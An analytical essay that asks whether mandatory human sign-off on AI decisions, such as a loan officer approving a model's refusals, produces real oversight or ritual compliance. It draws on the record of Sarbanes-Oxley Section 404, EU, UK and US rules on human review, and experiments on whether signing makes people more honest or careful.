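# Human sign-off on AI decisions: oversight or ritual, judged by the record of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404

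## What SOX 404 requires, and why it bears on human review of AI decisions

Human sign-off on an AI decision is a recorded statement by a named person that they have reviewed or approved an AI system's recommendation. Some laws require it, and some organisations require it of their own staff. For example, a bank might use a model to assess loan applications. When the model recommends a refusal, a loan officer sees the recommendation on screen and must click a button marked "reviewed" before the refusal goes out. The bank then has a record, with a name and time, that a person looked at the case.

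That record looks the same whether the officer studied the applicant's bank statements for ten minutes or pressed the button after two seconds. So does a duty to sign off lead people to catch the model's mistakes, or does it mostly produce signatures? Financial reporting has had a similar duty since the mid-2000s, when Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a 2002 US law, began requiring public companies to assess the procedures behind their accounts and report on whether those procedures work. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor test them. There are now about two decades of evidence on what people do when the law makes them review, document and sign.

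### What Enron and WorldCom exposed

Congress passed the Act after a run of accounting scandals. The scandal at Enron, a Houston energy company, is the most similar to the loan officer example because Enron had a sign-off procedure. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed partnerships that did business with Enron, so he had an interest in both parties to each deal. The board accepted this on the understanding that other senior officers would review each deal.

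Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, the inquiry that Enron's board commissioned, called the approval forms used in those reviews "a formality that provided little control". The forms came with check marks already printed in the compliance boxes, so an officer only had to sign. One question, easily answered "no", asked whether any third party had advised Enron that the deal was unfair. The chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, saw his role mainly as confirming that the right people in the business units had signed. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, said he would sign if Causey and the chief risk officer had signed.

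Winokur had chaired the board committee that endorsed one of the partnerships, so the inquiry had some reason to blame managers more than directors. But in July 2002 a U.S. Senate subcommittee that harshly criticized the directors accepted the same account of the forms. It noted that some deals closed before the paperwork was complete, and that Causey and the risk officer had considered only narrow procedural or risk issues, not whether a deal was fair to Enron overall.

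In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997. The corrections removed $508 million of profit from 1997 to 2000, about a fifth of what the company had reported for those years. Enron filed for bankruptcy within a month.

At WorldCom, a telephone company, controls were often missing. A committee of directors new to the company found, in its *Report of Investigation* (2003), more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. General accounting staff would book entries of hundreds of millions of dollars on a senior manager's spoken or e-mailed instruction, with little or no other documentation. The largest scheme involved the fees WorldCom paid to use other companies' networks. These were running costs, but WorldCom recorded billions of dollars of them as assets. As the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom* explains, this raised reported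 profit and assets, because a running cost reduces profit at once while the cost of an asset reduces it gradually over later years. WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the scheme, the company announced it on June 25, 2002, and the Act became law five weeks later.

### Who signs what

The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* requires separate statements about a company's accounts and about the procedures that produce them. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement. Section 906 requires a further certification, with criminal penalties for violations.

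"As far as they know" is a large qualification, since an officer who knows little can sign honestly. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the same officers to certify that they designed the company's controls so that important information reaches them, evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days, and told the auditors about any fraud involving employees with a significant role in the controls.

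Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors in its financial statements. For example, a company may bar the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice from also releasing the payment. Or a manager may compare each month's travel costs with the budget, ask about anything odd and sign the sheet. Accountants call the second a management review control, and it is the closest thing in accounting to the loan officer's click. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to oversee auditors, explains in *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* that Section 404 does not cover a company's controls over its operations or its compliance with other laws.

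Section 404(a) makes management accept responsibility for internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) in the annual report and state whether it was effective at the end of the year. Management cannot call ICFR effective if the company has even one material weakness. *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), defines a material weakness as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting past the controls. "Material" means, roughly, big enough to matter to an investor. If nobody at a company compares its records for its main bank account with the bank's statements, the company probably has a material weakness, even if the cash figure in its accounts is correct. One group of commenters asked the SEC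 to count only weaknesses with a better than even chance of letting a material error through. The SEC refused because companies could then have carried more risk before disclosing it, and investors would have had reason to wonder what "effective" meant.

A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published. WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million for the second quarter of 2001, but it had recorded $560 million of running costs as assets. Counting those costs as expenses turns the profit into a loss of $401 million.

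A company can have a material weakness in its controls without having to restate its accounts, and it can have to restate them without having a material weakness. Lawrence Cunningham, a corporate governance scholar and critic of Section 404, argued in testimony to Congress that effective controls are neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate accounts (*Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, 2025). He is right about the logic, and it also applies to AI, since a bank can have an admirable procedure for reviewing AI decisions and still refuse the wrong applicants. Whether better controls tend to produce better accounts is a disputed empirical question.

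### The outside test

Under Section 404(b), the firm that audits a company's accounts must also report on the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). Auditors at first gave two opinions, one on management's assessment and one on the controls. In 2007 the SEC dropped the first and kept the second. About half of those who commented on the change objected. They wanted auditors to focus on management's assessment process and do some direct testing of controls, which would have cost companies less. The SEC answered that an auditor who only evaluated management's work might not learn enough to judge whether management's conclusion was correct.

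The argument applies fairly directly to the bank. An outside assessor who reads the bank's review policy and counts the clicks has examined the bank's own account of its reviews. To find out whether the loan officers catch errors, the assessor has to look at loan decisions.

An outside tester can also fail. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, billed the company $5.7 million for advice on the Fastow partnerships and a related entity, on top of its audit fees, according to Powers and colleagues. The Act restricts the sale of such advice to audit clients. It also gives the PCAOB power to set standards for auditors, inspect their firms and discipline them. The PCAOB's five members work full time and may not share in an accounting firm's profits, and the board is funded mainly by fees on public companies, brokers and dealers.

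In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the outside test in 404(b). In 2012 it also exempted "emerging growth companies", a status a company can keep for about five years after it first sells shares to the public. In a proposal that would widen the exemption, the SEC (2026) put the smallest class of filers at 51.9% of reporting companies in 2024 but only 1.2% of the value of shares in public hands. All exempt companies must still assess themselves under 404(a).

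This exemption lets researchers study whether outside testing matters. Some companies assess their own controls with no outside check, while others do so knowing that an auditor will test the same controls. The two groups should differ if outside testing matters, but they also differ in other ways. Small companies often have too few staff to separate conflicting duties, and their top managers can more easily override a control. A plain comparison of exempt and non-exempt companies therefore mixes the effect of the auditor with the effect of being small. Comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold removes much of that problem, though the results may not hold for much larger companies.

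### Matching the roles

Each role under SOX has a rough counterpart in the loan case.

| Role under SOX | What the role involves | Counterpart for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Control operator | Examines figures, follows up what looks wrong, signs | The reviewer: the loan officer who approves, changes or rejects the recommendation |
| Management | Answers for the controls and reports on them each year | The deployer: the bank that uses the model |
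| Outside auditor | Tests the controls and gives its own opinion | An outside assessor who tests whether reviews correct errors |
| PCAOB | Sets standards for auditors, inspects and disciplines them | A regulator with power over the assessors |

The loan officer belongs in the first row with the manager who signs the travel-cost sheet, rather than with the chief executive, whose certification is the best-known SOX signature. A chief executive certifies one report a quarter, prepared by a finance department, under threat of prosecution. A loan officer may click "reviewed" many times in a morning, with far less at stake each time. Even if certification changed how executives behave, we could infer little from that about loan officers.

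The comparison fails in some places, most seriously in how errors are found. False accounts tend to come to light eventually, when the cash turns out to be missing or a new auditor asks for the documents. Researchers can then count restatements, though these cover only the errors that someone found, and Enron's went uncorrected for years. A wrong refusal of a loan may leave no evidence at all. The bank sees a default in its books when it lends to someone who cannot pay, but when it turns away someone who would have paid, it has no repayment record to prove the model wrong. It may therefore never learn from its files how many of its refusals were mistakes.

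SOX 404 and human review of AI decisions also differ in scale. SOX controls cover a process, and an auditor can test a sample of its operations and ignore errors too small to affect an investor. AI review often goes case by case, and even a small error can matter to the person affected. A $20,000 error is immaterial in a large company's accounts, but wrongly refusing a $20,000 loan may decide whether someone keeps a business. A bank can still test its reviewing as a process, and probably should, but good average results don't help an applicant who was wrongly refused.

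SOX reviewers also check people and systems that they at least partly understand. WorldCom's internal auditors made progress by asking questions, and the controller eventually admitted that he could not support the entries. The loan officer has nobody to ask. The screen may show reasons for the refusal, but they may not describe the calculation that produced it. The difference is one of degree, because executives also sign off on much that they don't understand. Skilling told the Enron inquiry that he did not understand in detail one of the largest sets of partnership deals.

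Finally, Congress wrote SOX with dishonest executives in mind, but the loan officer usually has nothing to hide. The officer is more likely to fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Penalties that deter fraud may do little to make a tired or trusting officer check more carefully.

### Substantive review and ritual compliance

A review is substantive if it changes the outcome more often when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right, by enough to reduce errors overall. The last condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 100 of them. A loan officer reverses 40 of the wrong refusals, a detection rate of 40%, and also reverses 5% of the 900 correct ones, which is the false override rate. The officer is eight times as likely to step in when the model is wrong. Yet 60 wrong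 refusals remain and the officer has added 45 wrong approvals, so the bank ends up with 105 errors where the model alone would have made 100. With a false override rate of 2% the total would fall to 78, and the review would count as substantive. (This treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which a bank or an applicant might well dispute.)

Ritual compliance means producing the required record without doing the checking that the record is meant to prove. Enron's pre-printed check marks are a clear example. The term does not cover every failed review. The officer who left the bank with 105 errors may have read the files carefully but checked them badly. More training or better information might help that officer, but would do little for someone who never opens the file. The bank cannot distinguish between these two reviewers from its log of clicks.

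## Laws that require a person to review AI-assisted decisions

Most of the main laws on human review of AI decisions require a person to take part in the decision, and some specify what that person must know or read. Hardly any provide for an outsider to test whether the reviews correct mistakes, as auditors test controls under Section 404(b), and none reproduces all of Section 404. Several of the rules changed in 2026, and some of the strictest do not apply yet.

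### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

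A bank can comply with Article 22 of the GDPR in two ways. It can let the model refuse applicants on its own, under one of the article's exceptions, and offer human review to those who ask. Or it can put a loan officer into every decision, in which case Article 22 does not apply. The bank then benefits from the officer's click even if the officer reads nothing, because the click removes the applicant's right under Article 22 to contest the refusal. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect the vast majority of AI deployments to fall outside the "solely automated" category, and suspect that outsiders will learn little about what the humans involved do.

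Article 22 does not specify how much the officer must do. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. At least one court has reasoned similarly. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the staff's role little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

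In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made the rules on automated decisions even harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had then refused the loan. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

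This test depends on how lenders use a score, so a loan officer's signature does not settle whether it is met. If loan officers follow the score in nearly every case, their approvals may carry no legal weight. But the Court did not define "strongly". The case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and the Court did not decide whether the same reasoning covers a bank's own model, though it is hard to see why an applicant should have less protection there.

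The GDPR does not require a company to record each review, but the company must be able to demonstrate that it complies, which gives it a reason to keep records. Regulators can investigate and fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but no outside body routinely tests the reviews.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the article was still unchanged in December 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal the article would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Member states settled their negotiating position on the package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Final talks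 cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) expects around February 2027.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The government once considered scrapping Article 22. Open Rights Group's *Removing the Right to Human Review* opposed this, arguing that the article had been instrumental in getting people remedies against unfair automated decisions. As a compromise, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026.

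Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not precisely define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated assessment of a person's characteristics), and it lets ministers specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. A token click should not count under the Act's own wording, whereas in the EU that conclusion depends on guidelines and case law.

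Yet the Act also gives companies much more freedom to make decisions without a reviewer. A British bank may now fully automate most loan refusals, provided it tells applicants and lets them make their case, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records. The new freedom probably reduces the temptation to employ a reviewer for show, but does not remove it, because a bank that can point to meaningful human involvement does not have to offer those safeguards. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of turnover. As in the EU, no one outside the company has to test its reviews.

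### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most AI used to judge creditworthiness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The Act divides the duty between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. The design must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, a concern that later experiments suggest is reasonable. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority,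 and to support them.

Laux and Ruschemeier find a mismatch in this division because only the provider has a duty concerning awareness of automation bias, but the bias appears among the deployer's loan officers, whose workload and targets the provider does not control. They also think the duty will be hard to enforce. To prove that an officer relied too much on the model, a regulator would often need to know the right decision, and for many decisions, including the bank's refusals, nobody knows it.

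A regulator can learn more about the AI system than about its reviewer from the records the Act requires. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but for most systems the logs need not show who reviewed an output or what they did with it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them, though this would not show how carefully they checked.

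Most providers of high-risk systems outside biometrics are allowed to assess their own compliance. This resembles management's report under Section 404(a), but with no equivalent of the auditor's test under 404(b). Authorities can investigate, and breaches of the oversight duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

None of this binds a bank yet. The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as the loan model, as 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws that the Act still lists for this purpose, the date is 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by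 national authorities. The regulation also softened a general duty on staff knowledge. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

The amended text of the AI Act that Osborne Clarke (2026) published keeps the clause under which data protection law, including the GDPR, continues to apply. From December 2027 a European bank will therefore have to comply with both laws.

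### Four sets of rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on human review of AI decisions. The rules depend on the state and the industry, and they differ considerably in what a reviewer must do.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer that refuses a request must give the treating doctor, in its letter, the name and telephone number of the professional responsible.

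This sign-off is better than the loan officer's because someone who knows the patient can call the person who signed and dispute the decision. The law also lets state regulators inspect the software and requires insurers to review its performance periodically. But it sets no minimum time for a physician's review and does not require anyone to measure how often physicians correct the software. Regulators can fine insurers, and a wilful breach by a health plan can be a crime.

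California's privacy regulator defines a human reviewer most precisely. Its rules on automated decisions cover lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, and businesses already using such technology must comply from January 1, 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" a human decision. To fall outside them, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A business covered by the rules must tell people about the technology. It must also generally let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

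These rules also require businesses to assess the risks of automated decisions. In a requirement similar to SOX's, an executive must attest to the regulator, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried out the assessments. The first attestations are due in 2028. An executive can truthfully sign one without knowing whether any reviewer catches errors. Fines start at about $2,700 per violation and rise to about $8,000 for intentional ones. Much of a bank's lending data is exempt because a federal financial privacy law already covers it, so the rules may never affect the loan officer in the running example.

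Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original would have required companies to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. The replacement relies more on notice and appeal. If an automated system materially influences a decision against someone, such as one on a loan or a job, the deployer must explain the outcome. The deployer must also give the person a chance to correct wrong data and get meaningful human review, so far as that is commercially reasonable. Deployers must keep records of their compliance. The state attorney general enforces the law, which does not require an outside assessor to test the reviews.

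In April 2026 the federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. The new guidance may be the most relevant American text for the bank, though it does not require a loan officer to review anything. Like the 2011 version, it asks banks to have models checked by people with enough independence and expertise to challenge them, and to compare predictions with results. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI. A bank does not break the law merely by departing from the guidance, but examiners can still act against unsafe practices.

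The 2011 version treated overrides as evidence that a model might not be working as intended, and called for banks to track how the overridden cases turned out. A bank that tracked its loan officers' overrides this way would have some evidence of whether the officers were improving on the model, at least for the loans it made.

### What a bare signature would satisfy

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles for a human reviewer. A "gate" is a person without whom the process produces no decision, and a "switch" is a person who can change or stop a process that would otherwise run by itself. A person whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate, even if signing has become routine. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which on Baum and Laux's account means having someone prepared and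 able to correct the process.

The loan officer is a gate, since no refusal goes out without the officer's click, but may not be able to oversee the model. An officer who has ten seconds per case and no access to the applicant's bank statements does not oversee the decisions, despite being present at every one. An analyst who studies a sample of refusals each week and can have the model withdrawn may oversee it quite well without approving any loans, but the analyst's work would not count towards the bank's compliance with Article 22.

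A signature alone is therefore most likely to satisfy the GDPR, if "solely" is read literally, though the guidelines, the Uber judgment and SCHUFA all weigh against that reading. It would probably fail under the British Act and both Californian laws, which call for the reviewer to engage with the case. It would probably also fail under Colorado's appeal process and, once the oversight duties apply, under the AI Act. The banking guidance gives a signature no weight either way.

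As written, hardly any of these laws allows ritual compliance. But most only describe the qualities reviewers should have (competent, trained, authorised) or what they should look at, and none sets the share of AI errors reviewers must catch or requires anyone to measure it. An officer can meet every item in California's definition and still approve 95% of the model's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) comes closer to the right standard, calling oversight effective if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm. But the document expressly offers no legal interpretation, so no company has to meet that definition.

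Outside testing would help, and some AI laws require it. New York City's hiring-audit law, for example, requires an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools. But that audit examines the tool's results and provides little evidence of whether recruiters catch its errors.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

The most developed criticism of these laws is that they may do harm even when companies obey them. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials are free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

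Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws. The first is that people cannot do what the policies ask. The evidence available to him suggested that officials are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that telling them they have discretion does not help. The second is that a policy relying on an ineffective human check lends legitimacy to algorithms that governments should not be using. The agency and the vendor can both answer complaints about a faulty tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. That official then takes the blame for errors they may have had little chance of preventing.

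He proposes to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and, if it planned to rely on human oversight, provide empirical evidence that the oversight works. For the loan model, that evidence might come from giving officers applications with known outcomes, some with wrong recommendations, and counting how many of the wrong recommendations they corrected. Second, the public would review the agency's justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

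Green's proposal is stricter than Section 404 in that it would stop an agency from starting, whereas SOX lets a company operate with bad controls as long as it discloses them. But the proposal is incomplete, because an agency that produces its own evidence has an interest in the result, and a public hearing may not be a good place to find mistakes in an experiment. A private bank also has no electorate to approve its plans, so a regulator would have to do so.

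Green's first claim is empirical and depends on the strength of the experiments. The second is harder to establish, because a survey of policies can show that governments use human oversight to justify algorithms, but not how many bad algorithms they would have rejected without it. Some agencies might have bought the same tools and used them without an official's review. Still, the incentive he describes is real, and the GDPR gives companies a legal version of it, since adding a person can take a decision outside Article 22.

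The best reply is that human review can give people a way to contest a decision, as well as catch errors in advance. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, finds that the African Union, China, the EU, the United States and others have endorsed some right to have people review important AI decisions. The right to contest is one of the forms it examines. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a reason to want a human for this, which is that people can respond to new arguments and information in ways that a mechanical process cannot. For example, an applicant might show that the model used an old salary, which an officer looking at the original screen could not have known.

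Appeals also change which cases the reviewer sees. The officer in the earlier example reviewed all 1,000 refusals, corrected 40% of the wrong ones and reversed 5% of the right ones, which raised the number of errors from 100 to 105. Suppose the officer instead hears only appeals, and that 60 of the wrongly refused applicants appeal along with 100 of the rightly refused. The officer corrects 24 errors and adds 5, which leaves 81. Errors fall even though the officer is no more accurate, because 60 of the 160 cases reviewed were wrongly refused, compared with 100 of 1,000 before.

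This depends on wrongly refused applicants appealing more often than rightly refused ones. If a fifth of each group appealed, the officer would correct 8 errors and add 9. People who don't know a model was involved, or who have no time to write a letter, will not appeal even if the refusal was wrong. Nobody will appeal when the bank grants a loan it should have refused. Psyche also warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, and Green himself criticizes review after the fact.

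I would not want to defend sign-off before every decision on the strength of this reply, because it supports a different duty.

It is an argument for appeals, but under the GDPR a person's routine click before a refusal may take the decision outside Article 22, and the applicant then loses the right to contest it under that article. The rules in Britain, California and Colorado all give more scope for appeals, although in Britain and California a company can still avoid having to offer one by properly involving a person from the start.

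The table sets out the rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Review | Record | Outside test | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (in force) | A person takes part in the decision, or reviews it on request | No record of each review; the company must be able to show compliance | None routinely; regulators can investigate | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (in force) | "Meaningful human involvement", or review on request | As under the GDPR | None routinely; the regulator can investigate | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
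| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 for stand-alone systems) | Effective oversight by competent, trained people with authority | System logs for at least six months; reviewers identified only for remote biometric identification | Mostly self-assessment by the provider; authorities can investigate | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 1120 (in force) | A licensed professional decides on medical necessity | Name and telephone number in the refusal sent to the treating doctor | State regulators can inspect the software | Fines; a wilful breach by a health plan can be a crime |
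| California privacy rules (from January 2027 for existing uses) | An informed reviewer with authority, or else notice and an opt-out or appeal | Risk assessment, with an executive's attestation | None of the reviews; the regulator can investigate | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Meaningful human review after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable | Records of compliance | None; the attorney general can investigate | Civil penalties under consumer protection law |
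| US bank guidance on model risk (2026) | Independent challenge of the model; no review of each decision | Documentation of models and their validation | Bank examiners | None for departing from the guidance itself; examiners can act on unsafe practices |

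## Whether signing makes people check more carefully

Suppose two loan officers have the same files, time per case and power to overrule the model, but only one has to sign. Any difference in how well they catch the model's errors is the effect of the signature. Researchers have rarely made exactly this comparison. They have mostly studied how a signature might work. It might remind the signer of a duty to be honest or careful, or expose the signer to blame if something is wrong. It might also just tell other people whom to ask, which could be useful even if signing has no effect on the signer.

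### Reminding the signer

The best-known evidence for the idea that signing reminds people to be honest was a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman. They reported that people are more honest when they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they sign at the bottom. Signing first was supposed to make people think about ethics before they answered.

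In one experiment, 101 students had five minutes to solve 20 math puzzles for $1 each. They counted their own correct answers, threw away the worksheet and reported their earnings on a mock tax form. The experimenters could secretly match each worksheet to its owner, so they knew who had lied. The form's declaration began "I declare that I carefully examined this return", wording that would also suit a loan officer. The paper reported that 79% of those who signed at the bottom exaggerated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. In another experiment, a car insurer's customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Higher mileage can mean higher premiums, so the researchers took this as a sign of honesty.

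Moving a signature box costs almost nothing. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that Britain and Guatemala had tried it on taxpayers, with mixed results, and that a US agency credited it with bringing in an extra $1.6 million from government vendors in one quarter.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six new studies with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first. All five original authors had joined the project by the sixth study, which repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people. The original experiment had reported a difference in exaggeration of about one standard deviation, which is very large for such a small change. The repeat found a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The team also noticed that the odometer readings of the two groups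 of drivers in the insurance experiment had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed.

The team had posted the old insurance data, and in August 2021 the behavioural scientists behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated them. In the data, drivers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 500, none had driven more than 50,000, and hardly any had rounded their mileage. All five authors agreed that the data were fake, and the journal retracted the paper that year. Ariely, the only author who had dealt with the insurer, denied fabricating anything and implied that the company was responsible.

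The puzzle experiment also came under suspicion. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) found signs that someone had moved rows of its spreadsheet by hand from one group to another, and the suspect rows strongly favoured the published result. They wrote that Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing those data. She denies misconduct. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed her claims against the university without deciding whether she had committed misconduct, according to Chavez (2026) in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that she has since asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims.

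For anyone designing a sign-off, the failed replication matters more than the fake data. It came before anyone had shown that the data were fake, and it would still be evidence against the effect if all the original data had been real.

But the replication mainly concerned where people sign. Whether signing is better than not signing at all is less settled, and Kristal and colleagues make no claim about it. They mention two experiments in which people who signed at the bottom were no more honest than people who signed nothing. One is the 2012 puzzle experiment, which is best ignored because some of the rows that seem to have been moved came from the group that signed nothing. The other is a single study in which people rolled dice and reported their own totals.

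A larger experiment suggests that an oath's wording can matter. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths against no oath in a game where people could gain by evading tax. Their preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, reports that among 21,506 British and American participants, 10 oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant benefit, and the experts who had proposed and selected the oaths failed to predict which would work best.

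All these experiments measured lying about something the person already knew, such as their own puzzle score. A loan officer does not know whether a refusal is wrong until they check it, but they do know whether they opened the file. A well-worded declaration ("I have read this applicant's bank statements") might therefore reduce false claims to have done a review, even if it did not improve the reviews themselves. It would also have to keep working on the two-hundredth case of the week, whereas participants in these experiments typically signed once.

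### Exposing the signer to blame

An executive who certifies false accounts can go to prison, so certification should be a good test of whether blame makes people careful. In June 2002, a month before SOX became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) studied the 688 companies with an August 14 deadline. If investors learned something from the certifications, a company's shares should have risen when its executives signed or fallen when they failed to. It found no significant movement in either case.

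One reason for the null result may be that almost every company signed. Hirtle (2005) notes in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* that more than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the rest were already bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble. But she found that forty bank holding companies gained roughly 0.85% to 1% in value from certification, though the effect on the day of signing was significant only for those that signed at least five days early. She argues that outsiders learn more from a sworn statement about a bank's loans because those loans are hard for them to judge. Some other researchers have found gains among certifying companies in general.

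Haslem's study doesn't establish the conclusion he drew from it in Yeager's *FSU researcher* (2007), that certification "imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit". Share prices can show whether investors learned anything new in August 2002, but not whether executives spent July rechecking the accounts. If investors expected them to recheck, prices might not have moved on the day they signed.

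Studies of audit partners, the senior accountants who lead audits, come closer to the question because they look at the audited accounts. Britain began requiring partners to sign audit reports in their own names around the time of the 2008–09 financial crisis. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change, and with similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. In the first year, companies reported less profit that neither cash receipts nor normal business could explain, a common sign of manipulated figures. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and auditors expressed reservations about the accounts more often. Audit fees also rose.

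The American rule seems to have done much less. Since January 2017 audit firms have had to name the partner in a form filed with the PCAOB. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose in the first year and that audits finished sooner. But quality might have risen that year without the rule.

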